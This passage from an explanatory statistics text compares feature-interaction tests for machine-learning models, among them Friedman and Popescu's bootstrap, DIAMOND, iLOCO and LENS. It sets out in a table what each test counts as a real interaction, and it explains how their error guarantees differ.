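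Friedman and Popescu's bootstrap would probably reject the false interaction between x₁ and x₂. An additive model can represent 2x₁ + x₂ exactly, so a forest trained on the artificial responses would split in the same way as the original forest and get about the same score. Refitting to these responses can therefore expose a systematic error that replication confirms, if the additive model is accurate. In Gao and Sun's experiments, most errors shared by both models fell below the minimum strength, but this depends on the algorithm and its settings.

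Replication also has a cost in power, since each model sees only a third of the rows.

### What each test counts as a real interaction

The tests also disagree about what they are looking for.

| Test | What counts as an interaction |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap (Friedman and Popescu) | The score is higher than the same algorithm produces on additive data. |
| Forest test (Mentch and Hooker) | The forest's predictions depart from additivity on the grid by more than sampling error. |
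| Variance test (Welchowski and Edelmann) | Removing a feature's interactions changes the variance of the predictions. |
| DIAMOND (Chen and colleagues) | The response depends on the interaction even when all the other true interactions are known. |
| iLOCO | Leaving out both features raises the error by less than the sum of the two separate increases. |
| LENS (Gao and Sun) | The same algorithm learns the same pattern from new rows, at a minimum strength. |

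If the target function contains an interaction whose size is 0.5% of the spread of the predictions, DIAMOND counts it as real, but LENS rejects it as too weak. LENS counts proxy pairs as real if both models learn them, but they are false under DIAMOND's definition.

The tests' guaranteed error rates therefore measure different things. LENS limits the share of pairs on its list that fail to replicate at the required strength. The earlier XGBoost lists were consistent with that guarantee, even though two of the three pairs on each list were proxies that do not interact in the target function.
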